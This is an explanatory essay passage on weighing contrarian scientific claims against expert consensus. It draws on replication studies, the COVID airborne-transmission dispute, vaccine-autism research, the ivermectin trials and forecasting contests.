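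According to MDedge's *Is Red Meat Healthy?*, Zeraatkar pointed out that 4% is about what we would expect if red meat had no effect. This suggests there is no effect but doesn't settle the question, because all 1,208 analyses used the same people. Any oddity in that sample affected all of them, and a single survey can easily miss a small effect. A specification curve also gives good and bad analyses equal weight. If half the analyses of the coffee study didn't adjust for smoking, that half would give relative risks of about 2, the rest would give about 1, and the median of 1.5 would be wrong.

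Researchers often make different choices even when they try to make the same ones. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) asked nine teams to select the patients for an observational study that Albogami had already published, working from its written description. The teams had the same software and medical codes, so they differed only in how they interpreted the rules. On average, they fully matched the reference version on four of the ten rules for including patients. The groups they selected ranged from a third of the size of the reference group to ten times its size, according to *Forking paths in medical research! A study with 9 research teams* (2023) on Gelman's blog.

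This experiment shows how much the choice of patients varied, but not how much the final results would have. Still, it suggests that an outsider who tries to reproduce a medical study from the published article alone may get a different answer because they studied different people. That may be the fault of the article, for describing its rules for choosing patients badly.

### Reanalysing published studies on a large scale

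In April 2026, two large projects published their results on how well social scientists' findings hold up. The Institute for Replication, an international network of researchers, examined 110 articles from leading economics and political science journals. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) reports the results. The other project, SCORE, involved 865 researchers and sampled claims from 62 journals across the social and behavioural sciences. The Center for Open Science gives SCORE's main figures in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

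| | Institute for Replication | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Articles published in | 2022–2023 | 2009–2018 |
| Same data, same analysis | 85% reproduced | 74% reproduced at least approximately, 54% precisely |
| Same data, different reasonable analysis | 72% of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction | 74% of reanalyses reached the same conclusion |
| New data | 87% of significant estimates held up | 49% of papers replicated |

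(The figures for new data are not comparable. The institute's teams added material such as later waves of a survey, while SCORE tested the original questions in independent data.)

Both samples have limits. The institute chose journals that require authors to share data and code, so its figures are probably better than those for social science as a whole. SCORE's analysts looked for data from 600 papers and could obtain it for only 24% of them.

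In the institute's reanalyses, results depended most on how the outcome was measured. When a team changed that measure, only 45% of significant estimates remained significant, compared with 64% when it changed which people or observations to include and 78% when it changed the adjustment variables. The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, though many of these didn't affect the conclusions. Only three studies lost all of their significant results.

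These rates are a better guide than the finding that 35% of published trial reanalyses changed a conclusion, because they don't depend on which reanalyses journals chose to publish. The institute told its teams that the aim was not to overturn anything, and only 3.6% picked an article because they doubted its main results. But more experienced teams found lower rates of robustness, which suggests that beginners miss some problems.

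To test how much results depend on the analyst, SCORE gave each of 100 papers to at least five analysts. Of their reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2% found the opposite. All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion in about a third of cases, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026). If every paper had been equally likely to hold up, five analysts who each had a 74% chance of agreeing with the original conclusion would all have done so only 22% of the time, so the disagreement was probably concentrated in some of the papers. Experienced analysts diverged as often as others. Observational studies, which epidemiology relies on heavily, held up less well than experiments.

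### How much to trust one analysis

Suppose 50 competent outsiders with no stake in the result each reanalyse a study that supports the consensus. At SCORE's rates, about 12 of them would find no clear effect and one would find an effect in the opposite direction. If the other 37 see nothing worth writing about, the public will read only the 13 analyses that disagree. Because honest reanalyses make an effect disappear quite often, a contrarian analysis that does so has a likelihood ratio not much above 1, unless the contrarian can show that the effect also disappears in most other reasonable analyses.

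The same caution applies to a single study that supports the consensus, because its researchers also had a choice of analyses and a reason to prefer some results. Brodeur reports that the published results bunched just above the threshold for statistical significance, a sign of selective publication. The reanalyses showed no such bunching, and 43% of them were significant, compared with 53% of the original results. If official advice rests on one observational study with a small effect, a critic has good reason to call the evidence weak.

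A consensus usually rests on many studies, but some consensuses are much more vulnerable than others to the choice of method. Half of the red meat estimates lay between 0.83 and 1.05, so a reported 10% increase in risk could easily come from that choice. The link between smoking and lung cancer is so strong that no reasonable set of exclusions or adjustments is likely to remove it. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* (2021) warns that people can point to contradictory results to create the impression that scientists have no consensus, as opponents of climate regulation have done for years.

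When all the researchers in a field make the same questionable choice out of habit, an outsider who doesn't share that habit can help by showing how another choice affects the result.

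## Outsiders who proposed rival explanations

A critic who offers a rival explanation has to be right about the disease itself, which is harder than finding an error in a study. People who defend such critics often name mavericks whom experts ridiculed but who turned out to be right, and rarely mention those who turned out to be wrong.

Without the failures, we can't tell how often mavericks are right. Suppose 10,000 outsiders each propose a theory and 100 of the theories are correct. If the public remembers half of the successes and one in a thousand of the failures, it will remember 50 outsiders who were right and about 10 who were wrong. Judging by the famous cases, five outsiders in six are right, when the true figure is one in a hundred. (These numbers are invented.)

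### Checking a list of vindicated mavericks

Many of the success stories are also exaggerated. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a popular online list of ridiculed scientists and judged that only about a third fitted the story. He counted two as full matches. Hannes Alfvén's ideas about electrically charged gas in space were ignored for about thirty years, and geologists scorned J Harlen Bretz for decades for saying that a gigantic flood had shaped eastern Washington state. He counted two more as half matches, including Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose early work on black holes was attacked by a famous astronomer but quietly supported by other physicists.

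The other six had a much easier time than the list suggested. Svante Arrhenius's examiners were unimpressed by his thesis on charged particles in solution, but a leading chemist travelled to Uppsala to try to recruit him. Robert Bakker, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, had learned the idea from his professor at Yale. Alexander estimated that the scientists on the list waited about ten years on average for recognition.

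Alexander took the names in alphabetical order, so he didn't pick the weakest cases. But he did the scoring himself, partly from short online biographies, and the list's compiler wrote a reply. The list also contains only people who were eventually proved right, so checking it can't show how often mavericks are right.

Alexander thinks that later scientists often overturn a consensus, but that they are usually well-qualified insiders who act fairly soon after the evidence appears. He once thought he was defying the experts by worrying about unreliable research, until he saw a poll in *Nature* in which 90% of scientists said there was a reproducibility crisis. He had a similar experience with a popular test of unconscious prejudice, which researchers had been criticising in meta-analyses since 2009. In both cases he had mistaken what journalists and textbooks said for what researchers believed.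 Readers can easily make the same mistake with a contrarian article, which may dispute a view that few specialists hold.

### Established treatments that failed in trials

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 3,017 randomised trials of medical practices, of which 1,644 tested something doctors were already doing. In 396 of these, or 24%, the established practice was no better than an older or simpler alternative, which researchers call a medical reversal. For example, national guidelines recommended long compression stockings to prevent blood clots after a stroke, but in a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore them got clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't. The stockings also caused more side effects.

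The one-quarter reversal rate can't be applied to everything doctors do, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt and journals are more likely to publish surprising results. The team also counted a practice as established even if only some doctors had adopted it. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals reduces the rate to 13%.

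Herrera-Perez and colleagues recorded who paid for the trials, but not whether the investigators were outsiders. Industry alone paid for 9% of the reversal trials, and 64% had no industry money. These trials need patients, hospital staff and ethical approval, so it is safe to assume that medical researchers ran nearly all of them. The count is therefore a good reason to doubt a treatment that nobody has tested in a trial, but a much weaker reason to believe an outsider's alternative, which usually hasn't been tested either.

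### How COVID-19 spreads through the air

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Its officials believed that the virus travelled mainly in droplets that fall to the ground within about a metre, so they recommended keeping a distance and washing hands. They classed particles more than about 5 micrometres across as droplets and smaller ones as aerosols, which float in the air.

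Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Australia who studies airborne particles, organised a group of scientists who argued against this to WHO officials in April. In July she and Donald Milton, a physician who studies airborne infection, published an open letter supported by 239 scientists. Many of them were from outside infection control, though some had worked on airborne viruses for years.

Their objection to the 5-micrometre boundary rested on nineteenth-century physics. A small sphere falls through still air at a steady speed of

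v = ρgd² / 18η

where d is its diameter, ρ its density, g the acceleration due to gravity and η the viscosity of air. Because the diameter is squared, a droplet 20 times as wide falls about 400 times as fast.

| Diameter | Falling speed | Time to fall 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 micrometres | 0.8 mm per second | 33 minutes |
| 20 micrometres | 12 mm per second | 2 minutes |
| 100 micrometres | 30 cm per second | 5 seconds |

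Air in an ordinary room drifts at around 10 centimetres a second, so it can carry a 5-micrometre droplet from one side to the other. Droplets also shrink as they dry, which keeps them airborne longer. Only droplets wider than about 100 micrometres reliably fall near the speaker.

Katherine Randall, the aerosol scientist Linsey Marr and others investigated where the smaller figure had come from. They found that William Wells, an engineer at Harvard, had put the boundary at about 100 micrometres in 1934. Later researchers found that tuberculosis bacteria must get deep into the lungs to cause infection, and that only particles smaller than about 5 micrometres get that far. Health officials probably confused the two findings, and textbooks repeated the mistake for decades. By Goldman's reasoning about disciples, the textbooks' agreement added little evidence for the smaller figure.

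Infection-control specialists pointed out that people mostly caught the virus at close range. This was about as likely if aerosols spread the virus as if large droplets did (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because aerosols, like cigarette smoke, are also thickest near the person breathing them out. But if aerosols mattered, people should catch the virus across badly ventilated rooms and seldom outdoors, where the wind disperses aerosols. If the virus spread mainly through large droplets, being outdoors should make less difference, because droplets fall about as quickly there as indoors.

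Several kinds of evidence favoured aerosols:

- At a choir rehearsal in Washington state in March 2020, one singer was already ill. Of the other 60 people there, 52 fell ill, though not all of them had tests to confirm it.
- Three families caught the virus around neighbouring tables in a poorly ventilated restaurant in Guangzhou. Researchers watched the security video and found no close contact that could explain it. None of the 68 customers at the other tables became infected.
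- Researchers in Florida collected live virus from hospital air almost 5 metres from a patient.
- In a review of five studies, fewer than 10% of infections had happened outdoors.

None of this was conclusive alone, since choir members may have chatted during a break and people spend most of their time indoors. Opponents also had a reasonable argument that the virus wasn't contagious enough to be airborne. Someone with the original virus infected two or three others on average, while someone with measles, which everyone agreed was airborne, infects 12 to 18. But contagiousness also depends on how much virus people breathe out and how little it takes to infect someone, so an airborne disease can spread slowly, as tuberculosis does.

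Within days of the July letter, the WHO conceded that it could not rule out aerosol spread in crowded indoor spaces. It first called the virus airborne on its website in December 2021, about 20 months after Morawska's group met WHO officials. In April 2024 it dropped the 5-micrometre boundary and adopted the term "infectious respiratory particles" for particles of any size.

Alexander had described this sort of delay years earlier in *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* on Slate Star Codex. He divides a field into levels, with specialist researchers at the top, then researchers in the wider field, the committees that write guidelines, journalists and practitioners, and finally the public. An idea can be familiar to the specialists and still seem outrageous further down. Morawska's group contradicted an official position, but most researchers who had studied how particles move agreed with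 the group.

The case for airborne transmission succeeded, but it did not settle which masks people should wear. In 2022 Mark Loeb and colleagues published a trial in which health workers wore ordinary medical masks or N95 respirators, which filter out far more aerosol. The hazard ratio for infection with medical masks was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.69. The respirators could therefore have been considerably better or somewhat worse, so choosing a mask policy still requires other evidence.

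### Vaccines and autism

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor who studied bowel disease, published a paper in *The Lancet* about 12 children. According to *Exploring the Development of Vaccine Platforms*, he said the parents of eight of them blamed their children's autism on the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. He suggested that the vaccine had damaged the children's bowels and allowed harmful substances to reach the brain.

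Twelve cases couldn't show whether the vaccine caused autism, because toddlers get it at about the age when parents first notice signs of autism. Suppose 600,000 children a year are vaccinated around their first birthday, one in 200 is autistic, and parents are equally likely to notice the signs in any of the following 12 months. The parents of about 250 children a year would then notice signs within a month of the injection, even if the vaccine had no effect.

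The journalist Brian Deer reported in 2004 that the children had been carefully selected, and that a lawyer suing vaccine makers had paid Wakefield. Ten of the paper's 13 authors withdrew its suggestion about the vaccine that year. Deer later compared the paper with the children's records, and the *BMJ* called the study fraudulent, according to *Fraud Behind the MMR Scare*. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Deer had no medical training, so he too was an outsider who found errors.

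Other researchers had already begun to test Wakefield's theory when his fraud was exposed. Their tests mattered because the exposure alone didn't show that vaccines were safe. If the theory was right, autism should have stopped rising in places that gave up the vaccine, but diagnoses continued to rise in the Japanese city of Yokohama after it stopped using MMR in 1993. The theory also implied that measles virus would linger in the bowels of autistic children. In 2008 Mady Hornig and colleagues found traces of it in 1 of 25 autistic children and 1 of 13 other children, all of whom had bowel problems.

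The best evidence comes from cohort studies. *A population-based study of measles, mumps, and rubella vaccination and autism* (Madsen et al., 2002) followed 537,303 Danish children, 82% of them vaccinated. Autism was no more common among the vaccinated children, and their risk didn't depend on how long ago they were vaccinated. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid et al., 2019) repeated the comparison with children born from 1999 to 2010.

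Mark Geier, an American doctor and geneticist, and his son David, who has no medical degree, argued that thimerosal, a vaccine preservative containing mercury, caused autism. They relied heavily on a government database to which anyone can report a suspected side effect, so publicity and lawsuits can increase the number of reports. Manufacturers had removed thimerosal from nearly all American vaccines for young children by 2001. If the theory were right, autism diagnoses should then have fallen, but in California they were still rising in 2007. In 2003, Danish researchers had also compared children who received a whooping cough vaccine containing thimerosal with children who received the same vaccine without it.

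| Study | Comparison | Children | Relative risk of autism (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | MMR or no MMR | 537,303 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |
| Danish thimerosal study, 2003 | With or without thimerosal | 467,450 | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Hviid and colleagues | MMR or no MMR | 657,461 | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) |

(The 2019 figure is a hazard ratio.)

The 2002 study could not rule out a 20% increase in risk, but the larger study limits any increase to about 2%, if chance is the only source of error. About 1% of the children in that study had an autism diagnosis, so a 2% increase would mean two extra cases per 10,000 children. A smaller effect is always possible, and the CDC's rewritten web page relies on that argument. But Wakefield and the Geiers were trying to explain a large rise in autism. American estimates rose from one child in 150 in 2000 to one in 31 in 2022,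 and a 2% effect could explain almost none of that increase.

Confounding is a more serious worry than chance. Parents who notice early signs of autism, or already have an autistic child, may avoid the vaccine, which would make it look safer than it is. *Autism occurrence by MMR vaccine status among US children with older siblings* (2015) found that 73% of American children with an autistic older sibling had received MMR by the age of two, compared with 84% of other children. Hviid and colleagues therefore adjusted for autism among siblings, and found no consistent increase in any subgroup. Critics still dispute their study, as in the preprint *Hviid et al. 2019 Vaccine-Autism Study* (2025). A fair criticism is that the youngest children were not yet three when the follow-up ended, and doctors diagnose many children later than that. But late diagnosis would have to be more common among vaccinated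 children to hide a real effect.

Bias can also make the vaccine look harmful. In Atlanta, autistic children were more likely than other children to have had MMR by the age of three, probably because special preschool programmes required it. In 2014 Brian Hooker, a biochemical engineer, reanalysed these data and reported that early vaccination more than tripled the risk of autism for black boys. The journal retracted his article within months, citing undeclared conflicts of interest and doubts about his methods. We would expect an analyst who tries enough combinations of age, sex and race to find a large effect in one subgroup eventually.

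The largest study of MMR so far appeared in 2026. Todd Burstain and two colleagues at the University of Washington used American health records to compare children who had their first dose before age two with children who had not. CIDRAP's *No link between MMR vaccination before age 2 and autism* reports that they followed the children up to age eight and found no association with autism. The Hungarian news site ma.hu, in *2,5 millió gyermeket vizsgáltak*, gives the number of children as 2,560,035 and reports that the researchers also found no increased risk after a pneumococcal booster, another routine vaccine.

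Dolan (2026), in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link*, explains the study's close attention to timing. A family's use of health care affects both when a child is vaccinated and whether the child is diagnosed with autism. The comparison group presumably included some children vaccinated after turning two, so the study mainly tests whether early vaccination is dangerous. The Danish studies are better evidence about children who never had the vaccine. The new study uses a different source of data from a different country, so a shared bias is less likely to explain all the results.

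The first studies contradicting Wakefield's paper came within a year. By 2004 the US Institute of Medicine had concluded that the evidence favoured rejecting a link between autism and either MMR or thimerosal. Opponents of vaccination have since turned to aluminium, which is added to some vaccines to make them more effective. *Large Danish Study* (Statens Serum Institut, 2025), which covered more than a million children, reported no link between the amount of aluminium in their vaccines and autism or 49 other conditions.

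New studies have not ended the argument. The Logic of Science's *Vaccines and autism* (2026), a blog post by a critic of the anti-vaccine movement, reports that the longest list of papers said to support a link grew from 124 in 2016 to 228 in 2026. The length of such a list is weak evidence because anyone can add small or irrelevant studies. The false alarm also did harm. Vaccination rates in Britain fell sharply after 1998 and measles outbreaks followed, according to the review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*.

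### Ivermectin

Ivermectin is a cheap and very effective drug against parasitic worms. In April 2020, Australian researchers reported that it almost eliminated the coronavirus from cells in a laboratory dish, at a concentration far above what normal doses produce in the blood. Several small trials in patients then reported large benefits.

The best-known promoter of ivermectin for COVID-19 was Pierre Kory, an American intensive care doctor. In December 2020 he told a US Senate committee that ivermectin was a "miracle drug" and that people who took it would not get sick. Kory had treated many COVID-19 patients but was not a specialist in clinical trials. Podcasters and an anonymous website that collected favourable studies spread the claim much further. One meta-analysis of 15 trials gave a relative risk of death of 0.38 with ivermectin, with a confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.73. By August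 2021 American pharmacies were filling 88,000 ivermectin prescriptions a week, 24 times as many as before the pandemic.

Outsiders also found most of the problems with the trials. One of the most influential trials, conducted in Egypt, reported about 90% fewer deaths. Jack Lawrence, a medical student in London, noticed that parts of its text were copied from elsewhere. He then opened the data file by guessing its password, 1234. Some patients in the file had died before the trial began. Nick Brown, known for finding errors in psychology papers, saw that many patients' records seemed to be copies of others. The website hosting the paper withdrew it in July 2021. Lawrence and Brown worked with several other data checkers, and by October the group had found serious errors or signs of fraud in more than a third of the 26 trials it had examined.

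These discoveries greatly weakened the case for ivermectin. Andrew Hill, a researcher at the University of Liverpool, had published a meta-analysis in which the drug reduced deaths by about half. When he and his colleagues left out the suspect trials and those with a high risk of bias, the benefit disappeared.

In November 2021 Alexander reviewed about 30 ivermectin trials on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. He rejected most of them because of suspected fraud or poor methods, but the remaining 11 still leaned in ivermectin's favour. A reader later told him that his statistical test was too simple, and the right one made the benefit look clearer. Alexander thought worms might explain the apparent benefit, an idea he credited to Avi Bitterman, a dermatologist in New York.

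The worm *Strongyloides* can live in people for years without causing much trouble. Doctors often give COVID-19 patients steroids, which suppress the immune system and can allow the worms to multiply and kill. If some patients in a trial have worms, ivermectin can save lives without affecting the virus. This explanation predicts a benefit only where the worms are common. In 2022, Bitterman and colleagues compared 12 trials. The relative risk of death with ivermectin was 0.25 (0.09 to 0.70) in regions where the worms were common and 0.84 (0.60 to 1.18) in the others.

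That fits the prediction, but the explanation is unproven. Bitterman's team compared regions without knowing which patients had worms, and places where worms are common may differ in other ways, including how carefully researchers run trials. Alexander thought there was only about a 50% chance that worms explained some of the positive results. He was much more confident that ivermectin did little for patients without worms.

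Large randomised trials supported him on that. In the TOGETHER trial of 1,358 Brazilian patients, published in March 2022, the relative risk of hospital admission or a long emergency visit with ivermectin was 0.90 (0.70 to 1.16). This is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a miracle drug. In ACTIV-6, an American trial, patients on ivermectin recovered no faster than those on a placebo. Supporters of the drug said the doses were too low, but when the ACTIV-6 investigators tried a higher dose for twice as long, they again found no clear benefit.

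A British trial called PRINCIPLE was slightly more favourable to ivermectin. Patients who took the drug said they recovered about two days sooner, though it had no clear effect on hospital admissions or deaths. The patients knew what they were taking and judged their own recovery, as patients in the PACE trial did, so their faster reported recovery is weak evidence that the drug works. The first large trial to contradict Kory's claim came about 15 months after he testified, though his supporters did not give up the drug.

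### Why the aerosol scientists succeeded

The important difference between the aerosol scientists and the other critics was how closely their expertise matched the disputed question. Morawska had spent her career measuring how small particles behave in air. Wakefield, Mark Geier and Kory were all qualified doctors, so credentials did not separate the two groups. But Wakefield knew about bowel disease and Kory about intensive care, while their claims depended on comparing large groups of people, which neither specialised in.

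The aerosol scientists' theory also depended on fewer new claims. Scientists already knew that some diseases are airborne and how fast small particles fall. Wakefield's theory could be true only if the vaccine damaged the bowel, the damaged bowel leaked and the leaking substances caused autism. Even if each step had a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be less than 3%. And while many contrarians say that experts are biased, Randall and Marr could show where the experts' wrong number had probably come from.

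Lay readers may best distinguish these cases by how each claim fared as the evidence improved. The case for airborne spread first rested on calculations and a few outbreaks, and researchers later found live virus in hospital air. Ivermectin's apparent benefit shrank as researchers removed bad trials and ran larger ones. The larger Danish study of MMR narrowed the range of possible effects and barely changed the estimate. A real effect should usually survive better studies. But better studies take time, and a reader in April 2020 would have had only the physics and the critics' expertise to judge by.

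Alexander suggests in *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* that experts' reactions are another sign, since they tend to attack crackpots fiercely and respond to better contrarians with something like boredom. He doesn't think this rule is reliable, and the airborne case is a counterexample, since the WHO contradicted the aerosol scientists' view in capital letters.

Three cases can't show how often outsiders' theories are right. Even in a random sample, one success in three would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the success rate, and this section includes these three because they are famous and have clear outcomes. They are also poor evidence about what makes a critic succeed. Any irrelevant yes-or-no feature that half of all critics share has a one in four chance of separating the one success from the two failures, so about three of every dozen such features would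 separate them by chance. Closely relevant expertise and a simple theory would be good signs even without these cases, because they generally make a claim more likely to be true.

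## Forecasts by experts and by others, compared

A forecasting contest gives a fairer record than famous cases like Levitt's, in which supporters can quote his forecast for China and critics can quote his forecast for the United States. In a contest, everyone answers the same questions before the outcomes are known, and the organisers count every answer, including the ones people would otherwise forget.

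Contests also settle in advance what a forecast means, whereas during the pandemic people often argued about it afterwards. According to *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), a post on Gelman's blog, the columnist John Fund accused the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson of repeatedly overestimating deaths, but Fund had used the upper ends of Ferguson's ranges. The actual toll should nearly always fall below the upper end. Other disputed figures were conditional. Ferguson's team at Imperial College London projected 2.2 million American deaths if nobody did anything to slow the virus, so a lower toll in a country that closed its schools doesn't show that the projection was wrong.

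### How to score a range

Interval coverage is the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the true answer. Over many forecasts, about 80% of someone's 80% intervals should contain the true answer, and a much lower share means the forecaster is overconfident. High coverage alone doesn't make forecasts useful, because a forecaster can guarantee it by giving very wide ranges, such as between zero and 67 million deaths in Britain.

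The interval score deals with this by penalising width as well as misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to apply such scores to epidemics. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the range, if it falls outside)

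and a lower score is better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the penalty for a miss is ten times its size. Suppose 75,000 people die. The interval 20,000 to 50,000 has a width of 30,000 and misses by 25,000, so it scores 30,000 + 10 × 25,000, or 280,000. The interval 20,000 to 100,000 contains the outcome and scores only its width, 80,000.

This penalty gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Raising the upper end by one death adds 1 to the score, but lowers it by 10 if the outcome is higher still, so raising it improves the expected score if the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of a higher outcome. The same is true of lowering the lower end, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side, as an 80% interval should. Many contests ask for several intervals and a median, and combine them into a weighted interval score.

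### British experts and the public

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports a survey from April 2020 that asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople four questions about the pandemic up to the end of that year. For each question, people gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table shows how often the ranges contained the answer.

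| Question | Experts | Laypeople with high numeracy | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 36% | 16% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 40% | 12% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 42% | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 57% | 27% | 20% |

The experts were overconfident, but the public was much more so. The experts' median estimate of the number of deaths was 30,000, only slightly better than the median of 20,000 for all laypeople, and the official count reached 75,346. The experts did much better on the British fatality rate. Their median was 9.5 deaths per 1,000 infections and the public's was 40, while the later estimate was 11.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts may simply have known the early estimates of this rate, which is useful but would not show that they were better at forecasting.

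The researchers recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists. Most of the experts were statisticians or mathematical modellers, some of whom would count as outsiders to epidemiology. The survey is therefore good evidence that relevant training helps, but it provides little evidence on whether epidemiologists forecast better than a critic who is good at statistics. Three of the four "true" answers also depended on one team's estimates of the fatality rate.

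Recchia and colleagues also describe American surveys of specialists in modelling infectious disease. In mid-March 2020, the combined forecast of 18 specialists was 195,000 American deaths that year, with a range reaching 1.2 million. The final count was 379,705. The specialists did worse when forecasting less than two weeks ahead. Their 80% interval for reported cases on 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual count was 139,061.

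In early May, the organisers compared the specialists with users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts.

| | Median forecast of US deaths in 2020 | 80% interval | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 256,000 | 118,000 to 1.2 million | 1,082,000 |
| Metaculus users | 197,000 | 120,000 to 460,000 | 340,000 |

The specialists' median was closer to the truth, but the Metaculus users had the better interval score because their range was narrower and still contained the outcome. One question isn't enough to tell which group is better, but it does show that people without specialist training can compete if they practise forecasting, unlike most of the laypeople in the British survey.

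The experts the public hears from may also be worse forecasters than their colleagues. In earlier research on political forecasts, Philip Tetlock and colleagues found that experts whom journalists interviewed more often tended to be more overconfident.

### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

A longer test began in April 2020, when the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts set up the Forecast Hub. Universities, companies and private individuals submitted forecasts every week, and the Hub stored them, so nobody could quietly revise a forecast later. The organisers also combined the submissions into a single ensemble forecast, which the CDC used in its public statements.

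Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models over 79 weeks on their forecasts of weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead. They compared each model with a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at the latest week's level. Eighteen of the 28, including the ensemble, beat the baseline. The table gives the ensemble, the best and worst single models, a widely quoted model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, and the four models named after individuals.

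| Model | Who built it | Error (baseline = 1) | 95% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Forecast Hub | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | University researchers | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | Dean Karlen, a physicist | 0.64 | 86% |
| CovidComplete | Steve McConnell, a software engineer | 0.74 | 80% |
| RtDriven | Robert Pagano, unaffiliated | 0.77 | 72% |
| IHME-SEIR | IHME | 0.79 | 59% |
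| ESG | Robert Walraven, unaffiliated | 1.13 | 51% |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 3.17 | 87% |

Working at a famous institution did not guarantee accurate forecasts of deaths. Karlen's model did almost as well as the best, and three of the four individuals beat the baseline. The worst model came from a leading school of public health, although its intervals usually contained the outcome, so a few very inaccurate forecasts probably account for much of its error.

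The best-known outsider was Youyang Gu, a 26-year-old data scientist with degrees from MIT but no formal training in medicine or epidemiology, according to NDTV (2021). He built his first model in a week in April 2020. IHME was then projecting about 60,000 American deaths by early August, but about 160,000 Americans had died by then.

Gu used a standard epidemiological model, in which people move from susceptible to exposed, infectious and finally recovered. His program adjusted the model's settings until its output matched the daily deaths in each place, then ran the model forward. He took the usual incubation and infectious periods from published research, so he was relying on epidemiologists' knowledge rather than disputing it.

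Gu stopped forecasting deaths in October 2020, when dozens of other teams were forecasting them, and his model is not among the 28 that Cramer's team scored. In his own evaluation, the American death toll on 4 August fell within his ranges more than 90% of the time. That is a good result, but the forecasts were all of one number, so they are much weaker evidence than the same success rate on unrelated questions would be. He is also famous partly because he did well, whereas the Hub's scores include models that did badly, such as Walraven's.

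The ensemble did best overall because averaging cancels some of the models' errors. It ranked first less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time and beat the baseline in every state. A reader who had to choose a forecast in advance would have done better to use the ensemble than to look for another forecaster like Gu.

Even the ensemble was poor at predicting turning points. It tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. Across all teams, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead.

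Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow infections by several weeks and so come with some warning. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that the share of outcomes within the predicted ranges fell below 50% while cases were growing. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* is more critical, finding that about two-thirds of the case models did no better than assuming that cases would stay the same, and that ensembles did no better than other approaches. That study scored single-number forecasts by percentage error, so it gave no credit for a sensible range.

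### Human judgement and newer comparisons

*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) summarises three earlier studies that compared human forecasts with models, one on flu and two on COVID-19. People tended to beat the models at predicting cases, but in the COVID-19 studies their combined forecasts of deaths were worse than the models'. Counting only the people who called themselves experts did not change these results. One possible reason for the difference between cases and deaths is that people can anticipate a holiday or a new rule that will affect infections, while a model can estimate deaths fairly mechanically from infections that have already happened.

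In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, about pandemics, climate and other global risks. By 2025 enough of the answers were known to compare the two groups, and the institute found no clear difference in accuracy.

### Social scientists' forecasts

Social scientists have done less well than the British COVID-19 experts when compared with the public. The Forecasting Collaborative (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) ran two tournaments on subjects such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and reported the results in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change*. In the first, 86 teams received past data and submitted 359 sets of monthly forecasts for the following year, which they could update six months later.

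On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical methods, such as using the historical average or extending a straight line. They also did no better than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public, though this comparison may slightly overstate the public's accuracy, since combining forecasts reduces error. Scientists were more accurate if they had expertise in the particular subject, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data.

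These results are a good reason to ignore a sociologist's confident prediction about next year's polarisation, but a weaker reason to doubt what sociologists say about its causes. Many things affect an average from month to month, and a researcher may understand one of them well without being able to predict the rest.

### Ioannidis's early estimates

Ioannidis, who worked on the Santa Clara survey, is a professor of medicine and epidemiology, so he was a dissenting insider when he questioned the pandemic response. In *A fiasco in the making* (Ioannidis, 2020), he warned in March that governments were making huge decisions without reliable data. He calculated that if 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, there would be about 10,000 deaths. The 0.3% was his mid-range guess, based on an outbreak on the *Diamond Princess* cruise ship.

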